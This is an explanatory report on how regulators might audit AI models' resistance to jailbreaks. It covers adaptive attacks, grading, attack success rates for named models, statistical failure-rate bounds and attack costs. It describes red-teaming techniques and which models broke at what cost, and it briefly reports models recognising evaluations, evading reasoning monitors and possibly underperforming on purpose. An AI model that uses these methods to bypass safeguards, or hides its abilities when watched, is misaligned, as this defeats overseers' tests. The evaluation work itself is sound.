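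On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump under which an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's internal controls work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also doesn't specify whether the auditors will attack the models or mainly review the companies' procedures.

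In the UK, AISI depends on developers to give it access to hosted models voluntarily.

### Choosing and paying the testers

A company's own red team knows where the weak points are and can start months before release, but it works for people who want to release the model. Government testers don't have that conflict, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons or hacking. But if the test is classified too, outsiders can't judge how hard it was. Contractors can bring specialist skills and publish their methods, but the company they are testing usually pays them.

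That payment is a serious problem. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the accord needs rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the argument is sound, because a company that only wants a pass has no reason to pay more for testers who are more likely to find a failure.

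A company could also hire several auditors and publish only the best result. If a weak system has a one-in-five chance of passing any single audit, its chance of passing at least one of five independent audits is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Requiring companies to register each audit before it begins would expose this practice.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. They also want a supervisory body for auditors, modeled on the one that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Companies could, for example, pay a fee to the regulator, which would then assign the testers.

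A regulator should check the testers' skill as well as their independence. It could give them a second system, unannounced, whose weaknesses it already knows. If they can't break that system, their failure to break the first is only weak evidence that the first is safe.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The most common way to waste a testing budget is to spend it on old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve published defenses, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested with static collections of known attacks or with automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

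For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to the defense. They used three kinds of automated attack and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defenses. Static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two prompt injection defenses, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The competition's participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defenses and 178 on the other.

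These percentages do not carry over to commercial products. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense alone, while a company like Anthropic combines several. They also set no tight limit on computing, because they wanted to learn whether the defenses could be broken, not how much computing it would take. One well-known automated attack makes 256,000 queries to produce a single string of 20 tokens, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a service that monitors its users.

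The results show that passing a static test is weak evidence that a system is strong. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. If strong systems pass a static test 99% of the time and weak ones 90%, a pass raises the probability that the system is strong from 50% to only 52%. If strong systems pass an adaptive test 60% of the time and weak ones 5%, a pass raises that probability to 92%. A static test is still useful as a low-effort first screen, because a system that fails it needs no further testing.

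For the adaptive part, the regulator should set a budget of hours, money and queries to match the attackers it is worried about. It should also tell the testers how the safeguards work, since computer security experts normally assume that attackers will find out. The attacks should come from both people and programs. Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people are still the best source of tailored attacks, but they are expensive and vary in ability.

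### Grading the answers

Testers may produce thousands of answers, and someone has to decide which are harmful. Human experts can tell whether instructions would work, but they are slow and expensive. Grading with a language model takes only a night, but the model is prone to marking an answer as harmful because it looks right, even if the instructions wouldn't work.

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested five automated grading methods on 154 answers that models gave instead of refusing. The answers looked harmful but were meant to contain errors. The methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. When Wu and colleagues rearranged the steps in ordinary how-to instructions so that they could no longer work, three of the five methods changed at most 17% of their verdicts.

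Their own method breaks an answer into steps, checks each step by web search, and then checks the order of the steps. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of sampled answers previously labeled as successful jailbreaks. The method is still far from reliable, since it accepted 42% of the deliberately false answers.

A stricter grader can miss failures that matter to a regulator. An answer with one wrong step may not work for a novice but still help someone who can spot the mistake, and a model that gives bad advice on a weapon has still failed to refuse. Wu and colleagues therefore offer their method as a supplement to refusal checks. An audit should record separately whether the system complied, whether the answer was correct, and whether the kind of attacker named in the claim could use it.

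It makes sense to let models sort the answers first and have human experts grade every answer that could decide the verdict, without knowing which company's system produced it. The experts should also read a sample of the answers the models marked as harmless, to check for failures the models missed.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much the choices made in a red-team audit matter. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests on 55 subjects. Another language model wrote the attacks, with only the access a customer has. When an initial grader flagged an answer as harmful, five models from five other developers judged it again, and Franco counted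 the attack as successful only if at least four of them agreed.

All three models faced two kinds of attack. In the tree search, the attacking model drafted several prompts, kept the promising ones and refined them, to a depth of three steps. In one-shot persuasion, it made one attempt, rewriting the request to sound legitimate. Each model faced 15,652 attempts.

| Attack success rate, as a share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
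|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Both attacks, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Both attacks, if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

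Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. Its overall rate was three times that of Fable 5, and persuasion worked 18 times as often. A regulator who assumed that a pass for Fable 5 also covered its successor would have missed this.

The older Fable 5 did well partly because it returned no text at all for 44% of the attack prompts. Those empty answers count as real protection when judging the product, since an attacker can't use them. But if Anthropic made the model less cautious to satisfy customers, much of its advantage against tree search could disappear, judging by the figures for the prompts it answered.

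The ranking also depends on which harm is tested. In cybersecurity, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, so an audit limited to cyberattacks would have ranked Opus 4.8 worst. A model's weak spots can also be lost in an average. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time when the subject was psychological manipulation.

Static attacks, which Franco ran only against the two older models, succeeded 97 times in 93,912 attempts. A static audit would have passed both.

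The study's main weakness is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped about equally with every kind of attack, and notes that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. This somewhat supports the direction of the result, but a model that writes better could well help most with persuasion, where the first draft has to work. Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the question.

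In other ways the rates probably understate the worst case, because no human experts took part in the attacks, the searches were short, and the judges never saw answers that the first grader had missed. On the other hand, Franco did not test the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, and no one has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale.

### Choosing the pass rule

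A regulator might require an attack success rate below 5%. In Franco's test, Fable 5.1 would fail if four of the five judges had to agree that an attack succeeded, but pass if all five had to agree. The rate also depends on the mix of requests, because adding ones the model easily refuses lowers it. The regulator therefore has to choose the judges, the requests and the limit before anyone sees the results.

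Goel and colleagues describe a different approach, which grades a system in one of five bands, from poor to excellent, by comparing its share of harmless answers with a reference distribution. They also report how far that share falls under attack. Buyers can use these results to compare products, but a high grade may only mean that the other systems are worse. Goel and colleagues call the results of the underlying safety benchmark "not guarantees".

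For worst-case behavior, it is better to fail the system after one confirmed successful attack within the budget. This rule fits a worst-case claim because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. It also takes less work to grade well, because the experts only have to confirm one failure. The rule is harsh, and every current system might fail given a large enough budget, so the audit should state its budget clearly rather than allow a few failures.

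The rule has to specify what counts as confirming an attack because, as Xu and colleagues note, some attacks that look effective don't work consistently when repeated. An attack should count as confirmed if the testers can make it work again. Requiring it to work most of the time would be too lenient, because an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, and trying again may take the attacker almost no effort.

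When a system fails, the developer will usually fix the weakness and ask for a second audit. Repeating only the successful attack would be a static test, so the testers need a new budget and the freedom to look for a way around the fix.

### Models that recognize tests

An audit assumes that a model behaves the same during a test as afterward. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, casts some doubt on this. It reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated, and in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

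A model's ability to recognize tests is probably a smaller problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. A tester trying to obtain an exploit writes much the same prompts as a criminal would, so a model that refuses the tester will often refuse the criminal too. But an agent that handles invoices correctly in an obviously invented company may behave differently in a real one. A model tested without safeguards could also recognize the test and perform below its ability, which would make it look harmless.

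Testers can make the test environment more realistic, for example by using real workplace tasks with private details removed. They can also run the same task with and without clues that it is a test and compare the results. A large difference would mean the audit can't support a claim about ordinary use. A small difference is weaker evidence that it can, since the model may have recognized both versions as tests.

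### Publishing the result

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a general minimum for the most capable models. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

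These levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the safety of the system, so a company could undergo a level 2 audit and fail it. Publishing the level would still help readers, because two audits can both end in a pass even though one team inspected the company's records and the other took the company's word.

The public report should give the model version, the test dates, the access testers had, the hours each tester spent, the grading rule and the number of successful attacks. It should leave out working attacks. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also propose that findings expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, since a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

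### What a pass entitles a regulator to say

After a well-run audit, a regulator could publish a statement like this: "In March, six testers spent 200 hours attacking the version of the system then on sale. They had standard accounts and a description of its safeguards, and they could revise their attacks as they went. Two independent experts graded the answers and found no working chain of exploits. The same team took nine hours to break a comparison system with known weaknesses."

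That statement is a procedure claim, so logs and transcripts can support all of it. The regulator may add that the system probably resists attackers with skill and resources similar to the red team's, but should label this as a judgment. The regulator may not say that the system is safe, that nobody can jailbreak it, or that it would withstand 400 hours of attack.

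## Turning test results into a failure rate for deployment

A red team can report what happened during a few hundred hours of testing. A regulator also wants to know how often the system will fail once millions of people use it, which requires estimating a failure rate from the test results. The simplest calculation starts from a test that found no failures.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer to a share p of requests. If testers pick n requests independently and at random, the chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

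(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.1%. A system that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A regulator who wants to cut that chance to 1% must use 4.6/n instead of 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises the 95% limit to about 0.16%.

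Public test sets are often small. StrongREJECT, a common set of harmful requests, has 313, so a test with no failures shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that fails once in a thousand requests would pass that test 73% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a system with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. Existing test sets are therefore large enough to detect common failures, but Kaur finds them several orders of magnitude too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

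Small test sets are also poor at confirming improvements. Suppose a developer says it has halved a failure rate of 0.1%, and a regulator gives this claim a 50% chance of being true. By Kaur's formula, seeing no failures in 520 prompts lowers the probability that the rate is still 0.1% from 50% to only 44%.

### What repetition does to a small rate

A failure rate of 0.1% gives little protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1%, this chance is 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

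In a large service, failures add up even without attackers, and a forecast of their number depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any other answer that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. The ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition, so a regulator needs to choose a definition before multiplying a rate by the number of requests.

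### Why real attempts do not follow the formula

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Two systems could both fail on 0.1% of first tries but differ when attackers try again. In system A, every request has a 0.1% chance of succeeding on each try. In system B, one request in a thousand always succeeds and the rest never do. After a thousand tries at each request, attackers would have succeeded on 63% of requests to system A but only 0.1% of requests to system B. A test that tries each request once can't distinguish the two systems.

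Most real systems lie somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each harmful request n times and use the results to estimate how the chance of success varies across requests. They then predict the share of requests that will survive a larger number of tries, N:

share unbroken after N tries = share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α.

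The exponent α is small when many of the requests are very hard to break. If attackers break 40% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the share still unbroken after 1,000 tries is 60% × 0.1^0.4, or about 24%, so attackers have broken about 76% of requests. In experiments, predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries from results at 100 tries had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

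The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to the text worked less often than a more specialized attack, but by the fifteenth try they had a higher success rate.

Researchers still disagree about the right formula for extrapolating. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and argues that the exponent α slowly rises with more tries. A statistical model fitted to at most 100 tries predicted the results at 10,000. If Biroli is right, a regulator who holds α fixed will underestimate how many requests a patient attacker can succeed on. Neither method covers an attacker who learns from each refusal.

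Failures are also linked across safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, together they miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. If all three miss the same attacks, the combined rate is still 1%. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) identifies this as a concern for AI agents whose safeguards rely on the same underlying model. Each step an agent takes also depends on the steps before it, so a hundred steps in one task are not a hundred independent tests.

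Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that when separate teams independently write versions of the same program, the versions tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. They also warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one setting to predict its reliability in another. A chatbot's users differ at least as much, and some look for the inputs it handles worst.

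### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Even when no answer in a test is harmful, some requests may have come closer to producing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, use this information to forecast failures in a much larger deployment:

1. Collect a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same source as the requests the deployed system will receive.
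2. For each request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behavior. This is the request's elicitation probability.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests, such as the riskiest one in 100,000.

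The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that when p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A thousand tests would probably have shown no failures, but 100,000 requests are likely to include one that elicits the behavior about once in 60 tries.

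Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

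Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because computing that is much faster than sampling thousands of answers. A model can give the same harmful instructions in many other ways, so this measurement misses part of the risk. A smaller experiment sampled answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

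The forecast depends on the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so a different sample could give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues never checked forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but that is a guess, because nobody has measured that part of the curve. The method also assumes that future requests resemble past ones and that attackers do not adapt. It best suits a developer with a stable product and a large sample of its own traffic.

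### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request one time in 10,000, estimating that rate by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to that request. With only 500 answers, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the same model.

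Researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal states as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. They sample answers from this version and correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If half of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

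Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of StrongREJECT's 313 requests without a jailbreak. The table compares the result with a test that takes one answer per request, with randomness switched off.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
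| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B look almost equally safe in the first column, but in the second, Qwen2.5-7B fails on more than twice as many requests as Phi-4. Some of these failures may be grading mistakes, because a language model judged the answers and even a small error rate can produce false failures over 10,000 tries.

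Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each request, none intended as an attack. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording. Testers therefore learn little about how a model handles a subject from its failure rate on one exact wording.

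Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

The method needs the model's weights, so a regulator can use it on open-weight models but would need the developer's cooperation for hosted ones. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

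In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) look for hidden risk without random sampling. They follow the model's most likely next tokens, keeping at most two at each step for eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings. They then use a second model to judge which openings are harmful, and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

Four small open models refused all 100 harmful requests with randomness switched off. But the total probability of harmful openings was still 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. These probabilities moderately predicted how often sampled answers would be harmful, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

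But a low score on direct requests did not mean a model would resist attack. When Kapoor and colleagues wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the worst result, the Qwen models' scores rose to about 91%, above Mistral's 78%. The method also leaves out unlikely tokens and everything after the eighth token, so a low score cannot rule out rare failures. The method is probably most useful for deciding where to test first.

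### A guarantee for a filter, and where it stops

The same statistics can provide a guarantee for a filter if its designers set aside fresh data to test it. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general-purpose language model into a filter by giving it written instructions to answer "block" or "allow". They choose the instructions so that the filter's miss rate, the share of attacks it lets through, stays below a set target.

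In the simpler of their two procedures, a program writes 20 candidate instructions using one set of examples. The researchers run each candidate on a separate set of attacks, count the misses, and compute an upper limit on the true miss rate. They discard every candidate whose limit is above the target, then choose the remaining one that lets through the largest amount of harmless content. Because any of the 20 candidates could look good by luck, they allow each one only a 0.5% chance of error, which keeps the overall chance at 10%.

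The second procedure repeatedly rewrites the instructions using the test results. Normally this would invalidate the guarantee, because the instructions could become tailored to the particular attacks in the test. The procedure avoids this by giving the program that rewrites the instructions only limited information about the results.

The targets were miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, each with 90% confidence. In one experiment, the second procedure used GPT-4o mini to detect instructions hidden in documents and 903 attacks to certify the filters. The filters for the three targets missed 2%, 11% and 20% of fresh attacks, respectively. The filter for the 10% target let through only 58% of harmless documents, compared with 86% for the other two. Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random divisions of the data. Every certified filter met its target on fresh attacks, though in one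 division the procedure could not certify any filter for the 20% target.

The guarantee covers a single try at each attack. For repeated tries, Jawad and colleagues offer only measurements. They took 30 attacks, prepared up to 100 variants of each, and counted an attack as successful if the filter allowed any variant. With the filter certified for a 10% miss rate, at most 7% of the attacks succeeded. With two filters whose instructions had been optimized for average accuracy, 80% succeeded, after 40 variants for one filter and 100 for the other.

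If the variants had been independent, a 2% miss rate would have let through about 87% of attacks after a hundred tries. The measured figure was only 7%, because a filter that detects one version of an attack often detects the others. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a low failure rate in deployment. Only two of the 30 attacks got through, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, so nobody adapted the attacks to this filter.

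The guarantee also holds only if future attacks come from the same source as the certification set. Jawad and colleagues write that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate it. *C-SafeGen* (2026) offers a similar guarantee, an upper limit on risk that holds with a chosen probability. Even if conditions stay the same, a 10% miss rate is far too high for the worst harms. By the 3/n rule, certifying a miss rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 fresh attacks with no misses.

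### How low a rate can testing show?

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, it would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

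Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a period without failures should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure for the chance of another billion to reach 50%.

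Fixing bugs as they appear has diminishing returns because the most frequent bugs show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli modeled this process using data from one program and estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the last one would have taken 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new bug. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. This is hard for an AI system whose safeguards keep changing.

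According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Chatbots have an advantage over flight computers because they get far more traffic. To show that a chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation in ten million, a regulator needs about 30 million conversations without a failure. A service with a hundred million conversations a day produces that many in about seven hours, but grading them is difficult. If the grader catches only a share s of failures and finds none in n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the number of conversations needed. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a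 thousand would also leave people with about 30,000 to read. This evidence becomes available only after release, when any failures have already reached users.

Before release, tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones help more than longer tests. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails to break a system, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence. Even if these percentages were measured, they would only help the regulator judge which kind of system it has, and would not give a failure rate for ordinary use.

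### What a regulator may write down

Each statement below uses an example from this section. The further a statement goes beyond the test, the more it has to assume.

| Statement | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "We sent 3,000 requests and our graders found no harmful answers." | The records are accurate. |
| "With 95% confidence, the system gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of such requests." | Testers drew the requests independently from the traffic in question, the graders catch failures, and the system has not changed. |
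| "In 100,000 requests, the riskiest will probably work about 1.7% of the time." | The conditions above hold, and the line through the ten riskiest test requests continues beyond the test. |
| "With 90% confidence, the filter misses at most 10% of attacks." | Future attacks come from the same source as the certification set, and each attacker tries once. |
| "Someone who tries each request 1,000 times will break about 76% of them." | The requests and the method of attack stay the same, the attacker does not learn between tries, and the fitted curve holds up to 1,000. |

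The regulator should publish the assumptions next to the failure rate, because a reader who sees only "fewer than 0.1%" will probably apply it to attackers as well. For attackers who study the refusals and change their approach, the regulator can only report how much effort they needed to succeed.

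## Measuring what it costs to break a model

In computer security, a system's work factor is the effort an attacker needs to break it. A safe is useful if it delays a burglar until the police arrive, so buyers want to know how long a burglar with good tools would need to open it. The same question suits AI models. A universal jailbreak almost always exists (AISI found one in every system it tested), so checking for one doesn't help a regulator tell a strong system from a weak one.

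*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying. A test that allows ten attempts would score both as completely broken. The paper argues that defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers instead of aiming for perfect robustness. This should work well against fraudsters, who stop when an attack costs more than it earns. A terrorist doesn't need to make a profit, but still has limited money, skill and time.

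### Four units of effort

Expert hours are the easiest unit to understand, but they are the hardest to reproduce because one red-teamer may need an hour for what takes another a week. They also leave out the years the team spent learning and building tools, and can leave out a lot of automated work. For example, AISI's staff used a custom algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of questions when they tried to get the recipe for a lethal mixture from it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

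A cost in dollars can combine wages, computing and access fees, although published figures often include only the fees. The dollar cost also depends on the developer's prices. If a company halves what it charges per request, its model becomes cheaper to break even though its safeguards haven't changed.

The number of queries matters most to a company that monitors its users, because each query is another chance to catch the attacker. But some queries can take far more work than others. In one attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, a single step involves running the model on 128 candidate prompts, while in another it involves filling in a template.

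Counting computing operations puts these attacks on a common scale, and the count is the same on any hardware. It leaves out human thought, so an idea that took an expert a month to develop adds nothing to the total. Outsiders also can't calculate it for most commercial models, because they don't know the number of weights, which the calculation requires.

### How long AISI's experts need

The best-known measurement in expert hours comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this increase as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

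The two times measure different things, however. The expert took ten minutes on the first system to find and apply a weakness that was already public, and seven hours on the second to develop a new jailbreak. If somebody published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only ten minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

The comparison also covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI saw much less progress on other subjects and on open-weight models, which Davies describes as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defenses. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness,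 so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break.

More recent tests have focused on cyberattacks. In April 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective. For Fable 5, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

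AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system after each one. OpenAI reports in its system card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results don't continue the trend from 10 minutes to 7 hours, because what was tested and the testers' access were different. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. A criminal would have none of this and would probably need longer. Still, in mid-2026 a well-informed government team could break some of the best-defended systems in hours or days.

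### FAR.AI's test of four models

Expert hours are hard to compare across companies unless the same experts attack every model in the same way. A program can do this more consistently. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks against the main models of four companies in June and July 2026.

They began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 are ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 are additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

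The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one subject. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and dropped it for that subject if it worked on fewer than four. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 other requests, again dropping any that worked on fewer than half, and ran only those that passed on all 72.

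The first three rows of the table give the main results. The other rows give a separate estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak in each subject.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
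| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over $14,000 | over $14,000 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

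The models refused nearly all of these requests without a jailbreak. In ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

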